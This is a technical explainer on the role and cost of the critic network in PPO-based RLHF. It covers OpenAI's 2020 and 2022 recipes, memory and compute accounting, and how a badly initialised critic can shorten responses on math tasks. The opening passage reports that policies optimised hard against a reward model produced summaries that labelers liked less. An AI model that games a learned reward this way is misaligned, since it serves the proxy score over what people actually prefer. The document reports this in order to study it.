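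The ablation showed that separate networks made PPO better at raising the reward model's score, but a higher score doesn't always mean summaries that people prefer. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers optimized policies to different degrees against an earlier reward model. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

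For the main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95, made four passes over each batch and trained on 1 million summaries. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or roughly 28 seconds of GPU time for each short summary. They list this amount of compute as a limitation. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training.

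The paper also compares PPO with best-of-N sampling, which involves no critic and no training. The supervised model writes N summaries, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model, as measured by KL divergence. For these short summaries, quality seems to have depended on the reward score and not on the method used to reach it.

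PPO's advantage over best-of-N is that the finished model takes less compute to run. With N at 64, best-of-N generates and scores 64 summaries for every request, whereas a PPO-trained policy generates one. This is a good reason to train the policy, but it doesn't settle whether the training needs a critic.

### 2022: one size of critic for three sizes of policy

With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted, including brainstorming, story writing and questions. Responses could now be up to 1,000 tokens long. The researchers trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter critic that started as a copy of it. A critic of this size cannot share a network with the 175-billion-parameter policy, so the two stayed separate, as in 2020,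 but the networks no longer all had to be the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for not using a reward model and critic with 175 billion parameters. Reward models of that size might predict human choices better, but their training was less stable, which made them less suitable as starting points for the critic. A reward model and critic that large would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. The researchers add that using the same reward model and critic size for every policy made it easier to isolate the effect of policy size.

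Starting the critic from the reward model forces the two networks to be the same size, so a team that wants a larger reward model must also train a larger critic or find another way to start it. For InstructGPT, the concern about stability helped limit the reward model to a size that suited the critic, even though the reward model defines the goal of training.

In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong PPO models. They give no figures for this comparison, which also doesn't isolate the critic because the reward model's size changed too. The smallest policy had a critic more than four times its size, while the largest had one with about 3% of its parameters. A critic has to predict how the policy will finish a response, which may be harder when the policy is far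 more capable than the critic, but they report no test of this.

Each policy trained on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight per prompt over the whole run. A batch held 512 responses, so training took 500 iterations. The researchers split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 and went through it once, which gives 4,000 updates. PPO's clipping threshold was 0.2, the KL coefficient β was 0.02, and there was no discount. Because the policy changed after every minibatch, clipping could affect only the last seven updates in each batch.

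| Setting | Summarizers, 2019 | Larger summarizer, 2020 | Largest InstructGPT model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Critic | Output layer on the policy | Separate, 6.7 billion | Separate, 6 billion |
| Maximum response length | 75 tokens | 48 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Responses in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 | 512 |
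| Iterations | about 3,900 | about 3,900 | 500 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| λ | Library default | 0.95 | Not stated |

The InstructGPT critic thus had far fewer iterations to learn in than the earlier critics, and it had to make predictions for much longer and more varied responses. It started from a reward model, which the 2019 critic could not do, but it still had to learn to make predictions in the middle of a response.

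The critic had its own learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ouyang and colleagues used 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the critics of the two smaller policies and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic of the largest. When they varied the learning rate of the smaller policies, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged unless they also trained the policy on ordinary text. The critic could therefore use a learning rate that was too high for some of the policies. If the critic and policy had shared a network and a single learning rate, the researchers would have had to slow the critic down or risk the policy diverging.

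PPO alone had made the models worse at some standard language tasks, so the final recipe mixed in updates on GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight pretraining examples for every response. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for the original pretraining of GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

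The reinforcement learning step thus used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. This figure doesn't isolate the critic's share, and much of it came from mixing in ordinary text, which doubled the training time, rather than from PPO. Ouyang and colleagues present the total as evidence that alignment takes little compute compared with pretraining. Because the total was so low and the critic was so much smaller than the largest policy, they had little financial reason to ask whether training could do without the critic.

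### A bandit problem with a critic at every token

Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's task a bandit. If it is one, the only useful prediction is the expected reward for each prompt, but their critic makes a prediction at every token, up to 1,000 times per response.

The bandit and token-level descriptions are compatible because they cover different parts of the process. The bandit description covers the policy's exchange with the outside, in which it receives a prompt and then nothing more until the response ends. The token-level description covers how the policy writes the response, and PPO needs it to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. Stiennon and colleagues, whose setup was much the same, therefore treat every token as a time step.

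Under the bandit description, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt could have replaced the critic as the baseline. InstructGPT sampled about eight responses per prompt, enough for a rough average, but at different points in training, while the policy was changing. A batch of 512 could instead have held eight responses to each of 64 prompts. Later critic-free methods group responses this way.

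Under the token-level description, credit depends more on the critic's later predictions as responses get longer. With λ at 0.95, the actual outcome has a weight of about 31% in the first token's advantage for a 24-token continuation, 9% for a 48-token summary and about 0.004% for a 200-token answer.

Ouyang and colleagues say they applied no discount but do not report λ, which is needed to reproduce InstructGPT or to judge how much errors in its critic could have distorted training. They followed the 2020 work in other respects, so they may well have kept its value of 0.95. If they did, the opening words of a 200-token answer received almost all their credit from the critic's predictions for later tokens and almost none directly from the reward model's score. In the 2020 work, the summaries were short enough for some of the score to reach the opening words directly at that setting.

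### What InstructGPT tested and what it assumed

There is strong evidence that the whole procedure works. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. The models trained with PPO beat models trained only to imitate human-written responses, so the gain did not come from the imitation step alone.

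These comparisons test the reward model, PPO and the critic together. They show that learning from human preferences improved the responses, but not how much of the improvement depended on the critic. Measuring that would have required a second run with the same reward model and prompts, but with a simpler baseline in place of the critic's predictions. The researchers report neither such a run nor the critic's accuracy, which they could have measured, for example, by comparing its predictions with the rewards of fresh responses.

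The InstructGPT team tested many other parts of the recipe. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Among batch sizes from 64 to 1,024, labelers rated the results of 512 best. A minibatch of 32 was slightly better than 64, but the team chose 64 because it made better use of the GPUs. They also varied the policy's learning rate, its starting weights, the length of training and the amount of ordinary text. None of these experiments removed the critic or changed only the critic.

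Keeping a critic was reasonable in 2022. PPO came with one, and both earlier papers had used it successfully. John Schulman, first author of the papers that introduced PPO and generalized advantage estimation, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The team mainly wanted to find out whether human feedback could improve a general assistant, and keeping an algorithm they knew well let them concentrate on the data.

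InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence about whether RLHF needs a critic, in either direction. The critic may have been necessary, since a simpler baseline could have made the updates too noisy, especially with so many kinds of prompts in one batch. Researchers who copied the recipe did not settle the question, because they all kept the critic.

### How the recipe spread

Ziegler and colleagues released their code in 2019, but only for the version with a fixed reward model and a policy of 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues found that by 2023 the code was hard to run because it depended on an old version of TensorFlow and ran only on a particular set of eight GPUs, which they could find at just one cloud provider.

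Huang and colleagues therefore rewrote OpenAI's original code in PyTorch and JAX, two newer software frameworks. In the post's Chinese edition, Hugging Face's *使用 PPO 算法进行 RLHF 的 N 步实现细节* (2023), they report that their learning curves closely matched OpenAI's on the style tasks. They intended the code for teaching and directed readers who wanted to train larger models to TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. They also published many details that the 2019 paper had left out, including how the value head processes the prompt and response together.

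Later work also reused the settings from 2020. When Huang and another group of coauthors reproduced the Reddit summarization work in 2024, they kept the batch size, number of passes, λ and β that Stiennon and colleagues had used for their smaller model. Keeping the same values makes sense in a reproduction, where the aim is to get the same result, but it is harder to justify for much longer responses.

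Other researchers took the approach beyond summarization. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues applied it to general instruction following, with reward models trained largely on machine-generated preferences. In a 2025 paper on mathematics problems whose answers a program checked, Yuan and colleagues called a λ of 0.95 typical.

Implementations differ in whether the critic shares a network with the policy. A separate network did better in the 2020 ablation, and InstructGPT used one, but *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* notes that many implementations still use a shared network body. Sharing avoids holding a second large model in memory, which for many teams determines whether they can run PPO at all. A training run described as "PPO" can therefore have a critic that is either a single output layer on the policy or a separate model with billions of parameters.

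## What the critic costs in memory, compute and serving

In the recipe OpenAI adopted in 2020, the critic is a separate network, often as large as the policy, so a training run stores and updates two large models. Papers that propose methods using fewer resources often say that the critic doubles memory use. *MemFactory* (2026), on a system for training agents that store and retrieve memories, argues that a critic about the size of the policy "effectively doubles the training memory footprint". *SPPO* (2026), on a variant of PPO with a smaller critic, gives the same factor for parameter memory. That factor is right for one common setup but much too high or much too low for others, and the critic increases training time by far less.

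### The memory account

Most of the memory in training goes to the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, of its gradient and its squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each step. In mixed-precision training the network computes with 16-bit weights, but Adam updates a 32-bit copy so that small changes aren't lost to rounding. A network being trained needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for the two averages. A frozen network needs only its 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter.

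*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that in PPO-based RLHF, the policy and the critic need memory for gradients and optimizer states as well as weights, while the reference model and the reward model need it only for weights. The table applies these requirements to three cases.

| | Four models of 7 billion parameters | InstructGPT, 175-billion policy | InstructGPT, 1.3-billion policy |
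|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 112 GB | 2,800 GB | 20.8 GB |
| Critic (trained) | 112 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 GB | 350 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 GB | 12 GB | 12 GB |
| Total | 252 GB | 3,258 GB | 131.4 GB |
| Critic's share | 44% | 3% | 73% |
| Total compared with no critic | 1.8 times | 1.03 times | 3.7 times |

These estimates leave out activations (the intermediate results a network saves for its backward pass) and the caches that speed up generation. The figures in the InstructGPT columns are calculated from the model sizes that Ouyang and colleagues report and are not OpenAI's own measurements.

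When all four models are the same size, the critic adds 80% to the memory for model state, not 100%, because the reference and reward models take up memory either way. The models' state would need at least four 80 GB GPUs with the critic and two without it. The common claim that the critic doubles memory is exactly right if a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, because then the policy and the critic are the only models.

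The critic's 96 GB was a small part of InstructGPT's training memory with the largest policy, but the biggest part with the smallest. Sheng and colleagues mention a more lopsided pairing, a 7-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of 70 billion each, chosen for better alignment. By the same calculation, that critic would take 81% of the memory.

### Measured memory

The measured differences are smaller than the estimates suggest. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using eight 80 GB GPUs. Their method freezes a critic from an earlier PPO run in which a program checked the answers. It uses the critic's prediction at the end of a response, corrected for length and converted to 0 or 1, as the reward, and the critic's predictions at earlier tokens as the baseline.

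Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO, which started from the same policy and critic but kept training the critic and checking answers with a program. Freezing the critic cuts the state of the two networks from 32 bytes per parameter to 18, which saves 7.0 GB per GPU when eight GPUs share it. Peak reserved memory, the most that the training software sets aside on each GPU, fell by 9.4 GB, from 32.4 to 23.0. They attribute the other 2.4 GB of the reduction to no longer storing activations for the critic's backward pass.

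Peak allocated memory casts doubt on this match between estimate and measurement. It counts only the space that data occupied, and it fell by just 3.1 GB, from 22.0 GB to 18.9 GB. If all of the critic's state had stayed on the GPUs throughout, allocated memory should have fallen by at least 7 GB.

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) also uses mathematics problems with programmatically checked answers. Replacing a critic as large as the policy with two much smaller ones cut peak memory by 20%, to about the level of GRPO, which has no critic. A full-size critic therefore raised peak memory by roughly a quarter in this setup. The increase may be so far below 100% because peak memory also includes activations and generation caches.

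### The compute account

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. For a critic with P parameters, predicting the values therefore takes about 2P operations per token. Training on the same token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, or 6P, so the total is about 8P.

The policy also needs 8P, for one forward pass to record the log-probabilities and then a forward and a backward pass to train. The reference model and the reward model need 2P each. If all four models are the same size, the total is 20P and the critic accounts for 40% of it. The same calculation, which leaves out generation and the extra training on ordinary text, puts the critic's share at about 3% for InstructGPT's largest policy and 66% for its smallest.

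Making several passes over a batch raises the critic's share slightly. With the four passes that Huang and colleagues used, the critic predicts once and trains four times, which accounts for 26P out of 56P, or 46%.

Generation takes much more time than its operation count implies because the policy must finish each token before starting the next, whereas the critic processes all the tokens of a finished response in a single pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows this in its cost formulas for each algorithm. Switching from PPO to GRPO removes the critic's computation and memory use, but token-by-token generation is still the main bottleneck.

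### Measured time

The runs for *Unlocking the Critic* show how the time divides in practice. Each step covered 1,024 responses and almost 4 million tokens.

| Part of a step (median seconds) | PPO with a trained critic | Frozen critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 | 176 |
| Computing log-probabilities | 43 | 42 |
| Predicting values | 38 | 37 |
| Computing advantages, copying weights | 6 | 6 |
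| Updating the policy | 160 | 156 |
| Updating the critic | 151 | none |
| Whole step | 582 | 421 |

Freezing the critic shortened the step by 28%, almost entirely by removing the 151-second critic update. To save memory, the team discarded activations and recomputed them during the backward pass, which raises the operation count for training each network from 6P to 8P. With that adjustment, simple operation counts predict a 40% time saving outside generation, close to the measured 39%.

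A frozen critic still has to predict values, so the comparison understates the time a critic adds. Subtracting the 38 seconds for value predictions as well leaves about 393 seconds for a step with no critic. By that estimate, the trained critic made each step 48% longer.

The increase is smaller when generation takes up more of the run. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter model on command-line terminal tasks, with hidden tests deciding the reward. Each attempt could take up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. With 2,048 attempts per batch, GRPO matched two versions of PPO while using 18–29% less estimated GPU time, so PPO used about 22–41% more. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. This comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. At smaller batch sizes, a critic can save more compute in sampling than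 it uses.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a figure in the same range. Adding a learned critic to GRPO increased training time by about a quarter compared with GRPO that rewards only the final outcome.

None of these three measurements comes from training on human preferences, where the passes through the reward and reference models would make the critic's share somewhat smaller. In an RLHF example from Sheng and colleagues, generating with the policy and training it took 58.9% of the time. The critic, the reward model, the reference model and everything else took the remaining 41%, so the critic cannot have doubled the training time.

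### The cost of obtaining a frozen critic

Li and colleagues used 388 GPU-hours for 300 steps of ordinary PPO and 281 for the same number of steps with the frozen critic. The resulting models scored about the same, averaging 41.8% and 41.1% on four sets of test questions. With a shorter response limit, training took 327 and 264 GPU-hours.

The frozen critic came from 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours for training and 38 for validation. Each later run saves 107 GPU-hours, so it would take nine runs to recover the 901. This calculation overstates the compute needed for the critic, because the same 800 steps also produced the policy from which every later run started. A team that already has a trained critic only needs to score 512 responses to set the length correction and the threshold.

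The calibration is necessary. In an earlier run that used the critic's raw prediction as the reward, the policy cut its response length by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The shorter responses would have reduced the run's compute, but the model had largely stopped reasoning.

### Serving the critic during training

Serving a model means keeping it loaded and running inputs through it. The critic needs GPUs at two stages of each PPO iteration, first to predict values for the finished responses and then to train. It is idle while the policy generates responses.

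Engineers can place the critic on the same GPUs as the policy or on separate ones. In 2024, the open-source RLHF frameworks each supported a single arrangement:

- DeepSpeed-Chat put all four models on the same GPUs and ran them one after another.
- OpenRLHF gave each model its own GPUs.
- NeMo-Aligner put the policy with the reference model and the critic with the reward model.

HybridFlow, released as the library verl, lets users group four models in any of the 15 possible ways. *Unlocking the Critic* used verl for its experiments.

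Placing the policy and the critic on separate GPUs lets them train at the same time, but leaves hardware idle at other stages. In one arrangement that Sheng and colleagues describe, the GPUs holding the policy and the critic are idle for a third of the time.

Moving the critic to its own GPUs would shorten each step but use more GPU time. With everything on eight GPUs, the step timed above took 582 seconds. If the critic had eight more GPUs to itself, its value predictions could run alongside the policy's log-probability pass, and its update alongside the policy's. The step would then take about 393 seconds, a third less, ignoring the time needed to move data. But 16 GPUs for 393 seconds is 35% more GPU time than eight GPUs for 582. The critic's GPUs would be idle for all but 189 seconds of each step.

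However, removing the critic doesn't remove the idle time that arises during generation, which GRPO also needs. *TIDE* (2026) examines training runs on mathematics and database-query tasks in which generation and training share GPUs. GPUs that finish their responses early wait for those still working on the longest ones, and GPUs with only a few responses left run inefficiently. Idle and inefficient time together took up 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step.

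The critic also makes it harder to divide GPUs efficiently. *OPPO* (2025) points out that the policy, the reward model and the critic in PPO-based RLHF place different demands on a GPU, so an allocation that suits one stage leaves capacity unused in another. *Nereus* (2026), a system that reassigns GPUs during training, notes that speeding up the policy does little if the critic is the bottleneck. A 6-billion-parameter critic could easily be the bottleneck when the policy has only 1.3 billion parameters.

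The critic is easier to serve than the policy in one respect. Because it never generates text, it needs no generation cache, and its weights don't have to be rearranged between generation and training. The system has to rearrange the policy's weights at every iteration, since the two stages work best with those weights split across GPUs in different ways. For a 70-billion-parameter policy this means moving 140 GB, which can take up to 36.4% of an iteration when the two stages use different GPUs, according to Sheng and colleagues.

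The critic needs its own optimizer, learning rate and checkpoints. In the *Unlocking the Critic* experiments, its learning rate was ten times the policy's. To resume an interrupted run exactly, engineers have to save the critic's 32-bit weights and the two averages Adam keeps for each weight, in addition to the same data for the policy. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter critic adds 84 GB to every checkpoint.

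### After training

Developers normally discard the critic when training ends, because the policy can write responses without it. The critic therefore adds to the memory and compute needed for training, but not for serving.

Developers can keep the critic and use it to guide decoding, the process of picking tokens when the finished model responds. For example, the policy might start several responses, and the critic's predictions could determine which one to continue. Every request would then require passes through a second network. A 7-billion-parameter critic would need about 14 GB of memory for its weights alone, and the system would also spend compute on the responses it abandons.

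Guidance of this kind saves the most if the critic can recognize a poor response early, which the critic from *Unlocking the Critic* could not do. Li and colleagues tested how often it scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem. After 256 tokens the rate was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It reached 84% after 4,096 tokens, but by then 62% of the attempts had already finished. The critic's scores separated hard problems from easy ones almost immediately, but that doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

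### Low-rank adapters

Training only a few of the parameters can reduce the 16 bytes per parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The frozen weights need 2 bytes per parameter, and the optimizer takes little memory because the matrices are small.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied LoRA to the policy and the critic in PPO. It also introduced Hydra-PPO, which keeps a single base model in memory. One adapter turns the base model into the policy and another into the critic. With the adapters switched off, it acts as the reference model and the reward model, using one output layer for text and one for scores.

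| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | Full models in memory | Batch size | Memory for models | Total memory per GPU | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimated) | 4 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 220 GB | not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 1 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
| Hydra-PPO, one shared adapter | 1 | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

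The 2-byte rule predicts about 56 GB for four frozen models and 14 GB for one, close to the measured values. Hydra-PPO used the memory it saved to process four samples at a time, which cut the time per sample by 65%.

The effect on quality depended on the model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-PPO's average win rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for PPO with ordinary LoRA and 48.6% for supervised fine-tuning. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ordinary LoRA did better than Hydra-PPO, at 56.6% to 52.3%. The researchers suspect that a small model has more trouble combining writing and scoring. They didn't run PPO with full training because it required too many computing resources, so their results show that adapters make PPO practical but not how much quality is lost by using them.

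Sharing one adapter between the policy and the critic saved 3.2 GB and about 1.5 seconds per sample, but the larger model's average win rate fell to 46.5%, below that of supervised fine-tuning.

### A value head on the policy's network

In 2019, OpenAI used a design that needs even less memory and compute, with a value head on the policy's own network. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses a value head with 101 outputs instead of the usual one, and reports that even this head is only about 0.006% of a 7-billion-parameter network.

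If all four models are the same size, moving the critic into the policy's network reduces the memory estimate from 252 GB to about 140 GB, the same as with no critic. It also removes most of the extra computation, because one forward pass gives both the policy's log-probabilities and the values, and one backward pass can train both the policy and the critic.

The drawback is that the two tasks can interfere with each other, which led Stiennon and colleagues to separate the networks in 2020. The failure of the single adapter three years later also suggests interference, although that adapter had only a small set of trainable weights for both tasks. Two adapters on one frozen base avoid most of this interference, since training the critic's adapter cannot change the policy's. Some researchers still use full sharing. Wei and colleagues cite SAPO, a recent method in which the critic uses the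 policy's network.

### Small critics

The critic can also be a separate, smaller network, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model. Liu and colleagues tested this directly on mathematics problems.

A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a critic of the policy's own size did. A 1.7-billion-parameter critic worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for a 14-billion-parameter one, while a 4-billion-parameter critic worked for both.

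To solve this, they averaged the predictions of two small critics. Simply adding a second critic helped little, because both started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same responses and made nearly identical predictions. They therefore split the responses to each prompt between the two, so that each critic saw every prompt but learned from different responses. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy.

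By the 16-byte rule, those two critics need about 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for one critic as large as the policy. This reduces the combined state of the policy and its critics by 38%. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller reduction in peak memory, the 20% mentioned earlier. Steps of roughly 800 seconds became only about 20 seconds shorter, so small critics mainly help teams limited by memory.

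The full method beat ordinary PPO's accuracy by about 3% with the 14-billion-parameter policy, but it also changed how the policy was trained. It ignored the advantages of tokens on which the critics agreed most closely and stopped encouraging variety at the tokens on which they disagreed most, so the gain is not evidence that smaller critics predict better. The researchers varied the size of the two critics from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, found that larger ones gave better policies, and recommend using the largest that fits in memory. Using more than two critics added computation without a comparable benefit.

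*SPPO* uses a smaller critic and gives it a simpler task. It pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic. By the 16-byte rule, this critic would need 24 GB, compared with 112 GB for one as large as the policy. It predicts only how likely the policy is to solve a given problem, not how a partial response will turn out, so it can't assign credit to individual tokens. On 200 problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's success rates.

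## Starting the critic, and how a bad start can collapse training

A critic needs starting weights, and PPO relies on its predictions from the first batch. In 2020 and 2022, OpenAI started the critic as a copy of the reward model, and much RLHF code did the same. This worked well enough for short summaries and chat answers. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported that on competition mathematics, starting the critic this way made a model's responses shorter and less accurate.

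### What a reward model learns about unfinished text

A reward model seems like an obvious starting point for the critic, because at the last token it already outputs the number the critic has to predict. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarization work, write that starting this way can greatly improve the first policy updates. They cite earlier research rather than a comparison of their own.

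Training adjusts the reward model's output only at the end of a response, so its outputs at all earlier tokens can be unreliable. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way can give arbitrary scores to partial responses.

The partial scores may still carry information. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored responses to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons, at several points before they were complete. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Some of that rise is automatic, because a nearly finished response shares most of its text with the finished one. The correlation could also be perfect even if every partial score were five points too low. That error would matter because PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from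 an actual reward.

### The false advantages in one summary

An example from Huang and colleagues shows how large the error can be. Their one-billion-parameter reward model outputs −4.87 after the first token of a summary and 0.65, the summary's real score, at the end marker.

If the critic is copied from this reward model, its prediction before the second token is the model's output after the first, −4.87. The KL terms are zero when training starts, so at λ = 1 the second token's advantage is 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52. If 0.65 is an ordinary score for this policy on this post, an accurate critic would predict about 0.65 throughout and every advantage would be close to zero, so almost all of the 5.52 is due to the critic's error.

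| Token | Critic's prediction before the token | Advantage at λ = 1 | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "en" (second token) | −4.87 | 5.52 | 0.23 |
| "GF" | −5.85 | 6.50 | 0.70 |
| "me" | −4.63 | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| "alone" | −3.93 | 4.58 | −0.22 |
| "?" | −1.83 | 2.48 | −1.24 |
| End marker | 0.24 | 0.41 | −2.24 |

The last column shows the advantages whitened as if the ten tokens with a known prediction were the whole batch. Their advantages have a mean of 5.04 and a standard deviation of 2.07. Whitening removes the five-point offset but not the slope. Most of the early tokens end up a little above zero, and the end marker falls far below it, although there was nothing wrong with ending the summary there.

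At λ = 1, these errors add noise to the update but no bias, by the baseline proof. At λ = 0.95, which Huang and colleagues used, the false credit is concentrated near the end, where the scores climb. "Me" gets 4.91, but a token 40 places earlier gets only 13% of that, about 0.63, plus or minus the contribution of the scores in between. Part of this credit depends on the tokens the policy wrote afterwards, so it can bias the update.

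Their larger models nevertheless trained well. One reason may be that the critic's initial error lasted for only a small part of the run. With value clipping at 0.2, a critic that starts 5.5 points too low needs roughly 28 batches to make up the difference, and the run had almost 2,000.

### Short responses: a rough start and the same finish

In 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* compared two ways of starting the critic, using dialogue models with 7 billion parameters and a reward model trained on human preferences. The critic began as a copy of the reward model in one run, and as a copy of the supervised model with a random output layer in the other. The two runs converged to similar results and differed only in how much they fluctuated early on.

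This suggests that what the reward model has learned about preferences gives the critic little lasting help. The critic is trained on a score for every response the policy generates, and it can learn what it needs from those scores.

The same researchers also tried value pretraining, in which the critic trains on the policy's responses until its loss is near zero, before the policy starts to change. Training became steadier. They recommend this in place of the usual learning-rate warm-up, and in their final recipe they copy the reward model and then pretrain the copy. They show training curves but don't compare the final responses, so their evidence is stronger for stability than for quality.

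Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with even shorter texts in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained models to write news summaries of about 20 words. The reward came from a classifier that judges whether the article supports the summary, not from human preferences. Their critic started as a copy of the supervised model, and they found that it needed separate training before its estimates were accurate enough to avoid "detrimental policy gradients". So they held the policy fixed for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

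Roit and colleagues don't say how much worse the summaries became without the delay. Still, their experience shows that an untrained critic can do damage within 20 words, and that starting it from something other than the reward model doesn't prevent this, because a random output layer also contains no information about the policy.

### Shrinking responses on competition mathematics

The best-known example of a critic's bad start ruining a training run comes from the ByteDance study by Yuan and colleagues. They used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of reasoning written out before the answer. The training problems came from past years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), plus some difficult artificial problems. A program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for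 a match and −1 otherwise. They used no KL penalty.

With λ at 0.95 and a critic started from a reward model, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the shorter responses, because on problems like these a model needs enough length to try an approach, check it and start again.

The checking program checks only the answer, so it did not reward short responses, which left the advantages as the remaining possible cause. The team plotted the critic's predictions against token position and found that early tokens had the lowest predictions and the most positive advantages. They concluded that a reward model gives low scores to incomplete text, so a critic copied from it underrates early states, and the policy learns to favor early tokens and write less.

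The last step of this account needs more explanation, because long responses contain early tokens too. The explanation is the length bias that follows from the error formula, in which predictions that are too low everywhere train the policy to stop early. Suppose they are 1 point too low, and the response would earn the same reward whether it stopped now or later. The end marker then gets a full point of false credit, while a token that continues the response gets only 0.95ⁿ of a point, where n is the number of tokens after it.

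| Tokens still to come | False credit for going on (λ = 0.95) | False credit for stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 |

The longer the policy would have continued, the better stopping looks. Whitening can't remove this effect because it shifts both numbers by the same amount. In the ByteDance runs, the critic's predictions rose with position instead of staying flat, but the result is much the same if they rise slowly, over thousands of tokens.

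### Value pretraining

The first remedy was to train the critic before updating the policy. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, generated responses with it, and trained the critic on the actual returns (the λ = 1 target). They stopped when the loss had settled and the critic's predictions accounted for enough of the variation in returns. They saved this critic and used it to start all later runs from that policy. With this start, the responses no longer collapsed.

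The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic learned the right range of values in the quick phase, and which tokens make a correct answer more likely in the slow phase. If they are right, a warm-up of a few steps that only corrects the range would miss most of the benefit.

To test this, they pretrained critics for 50, 100 and 150 steps, started training from each, and compared the policies after 100 steps of training. The share of AIME problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) was 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%, respectively. The team suspects that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic. The gain from 50 to 100 steps is large and also appears on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 43.9% to 48.5%. The evidence for overfitting is much weaker, because GPQA accuracy was almost the same at 150 steps,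 at 48.4%, and so was the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. One year of the AIME has only 30 problems, so a few of them can move pass@1 by several points.

### How the reward fades, and separate values of λ

A critic that starts well can still become inaccurate, because it keeps learning during training. With λ at 0.95, the final reward's direct share in the critic's target shrinks by 5% for every token further from the end. The share is about 0.006 a hundred tokens before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ a thousand tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues call this reward signal decay and say that early tokens cannot receive the signal.

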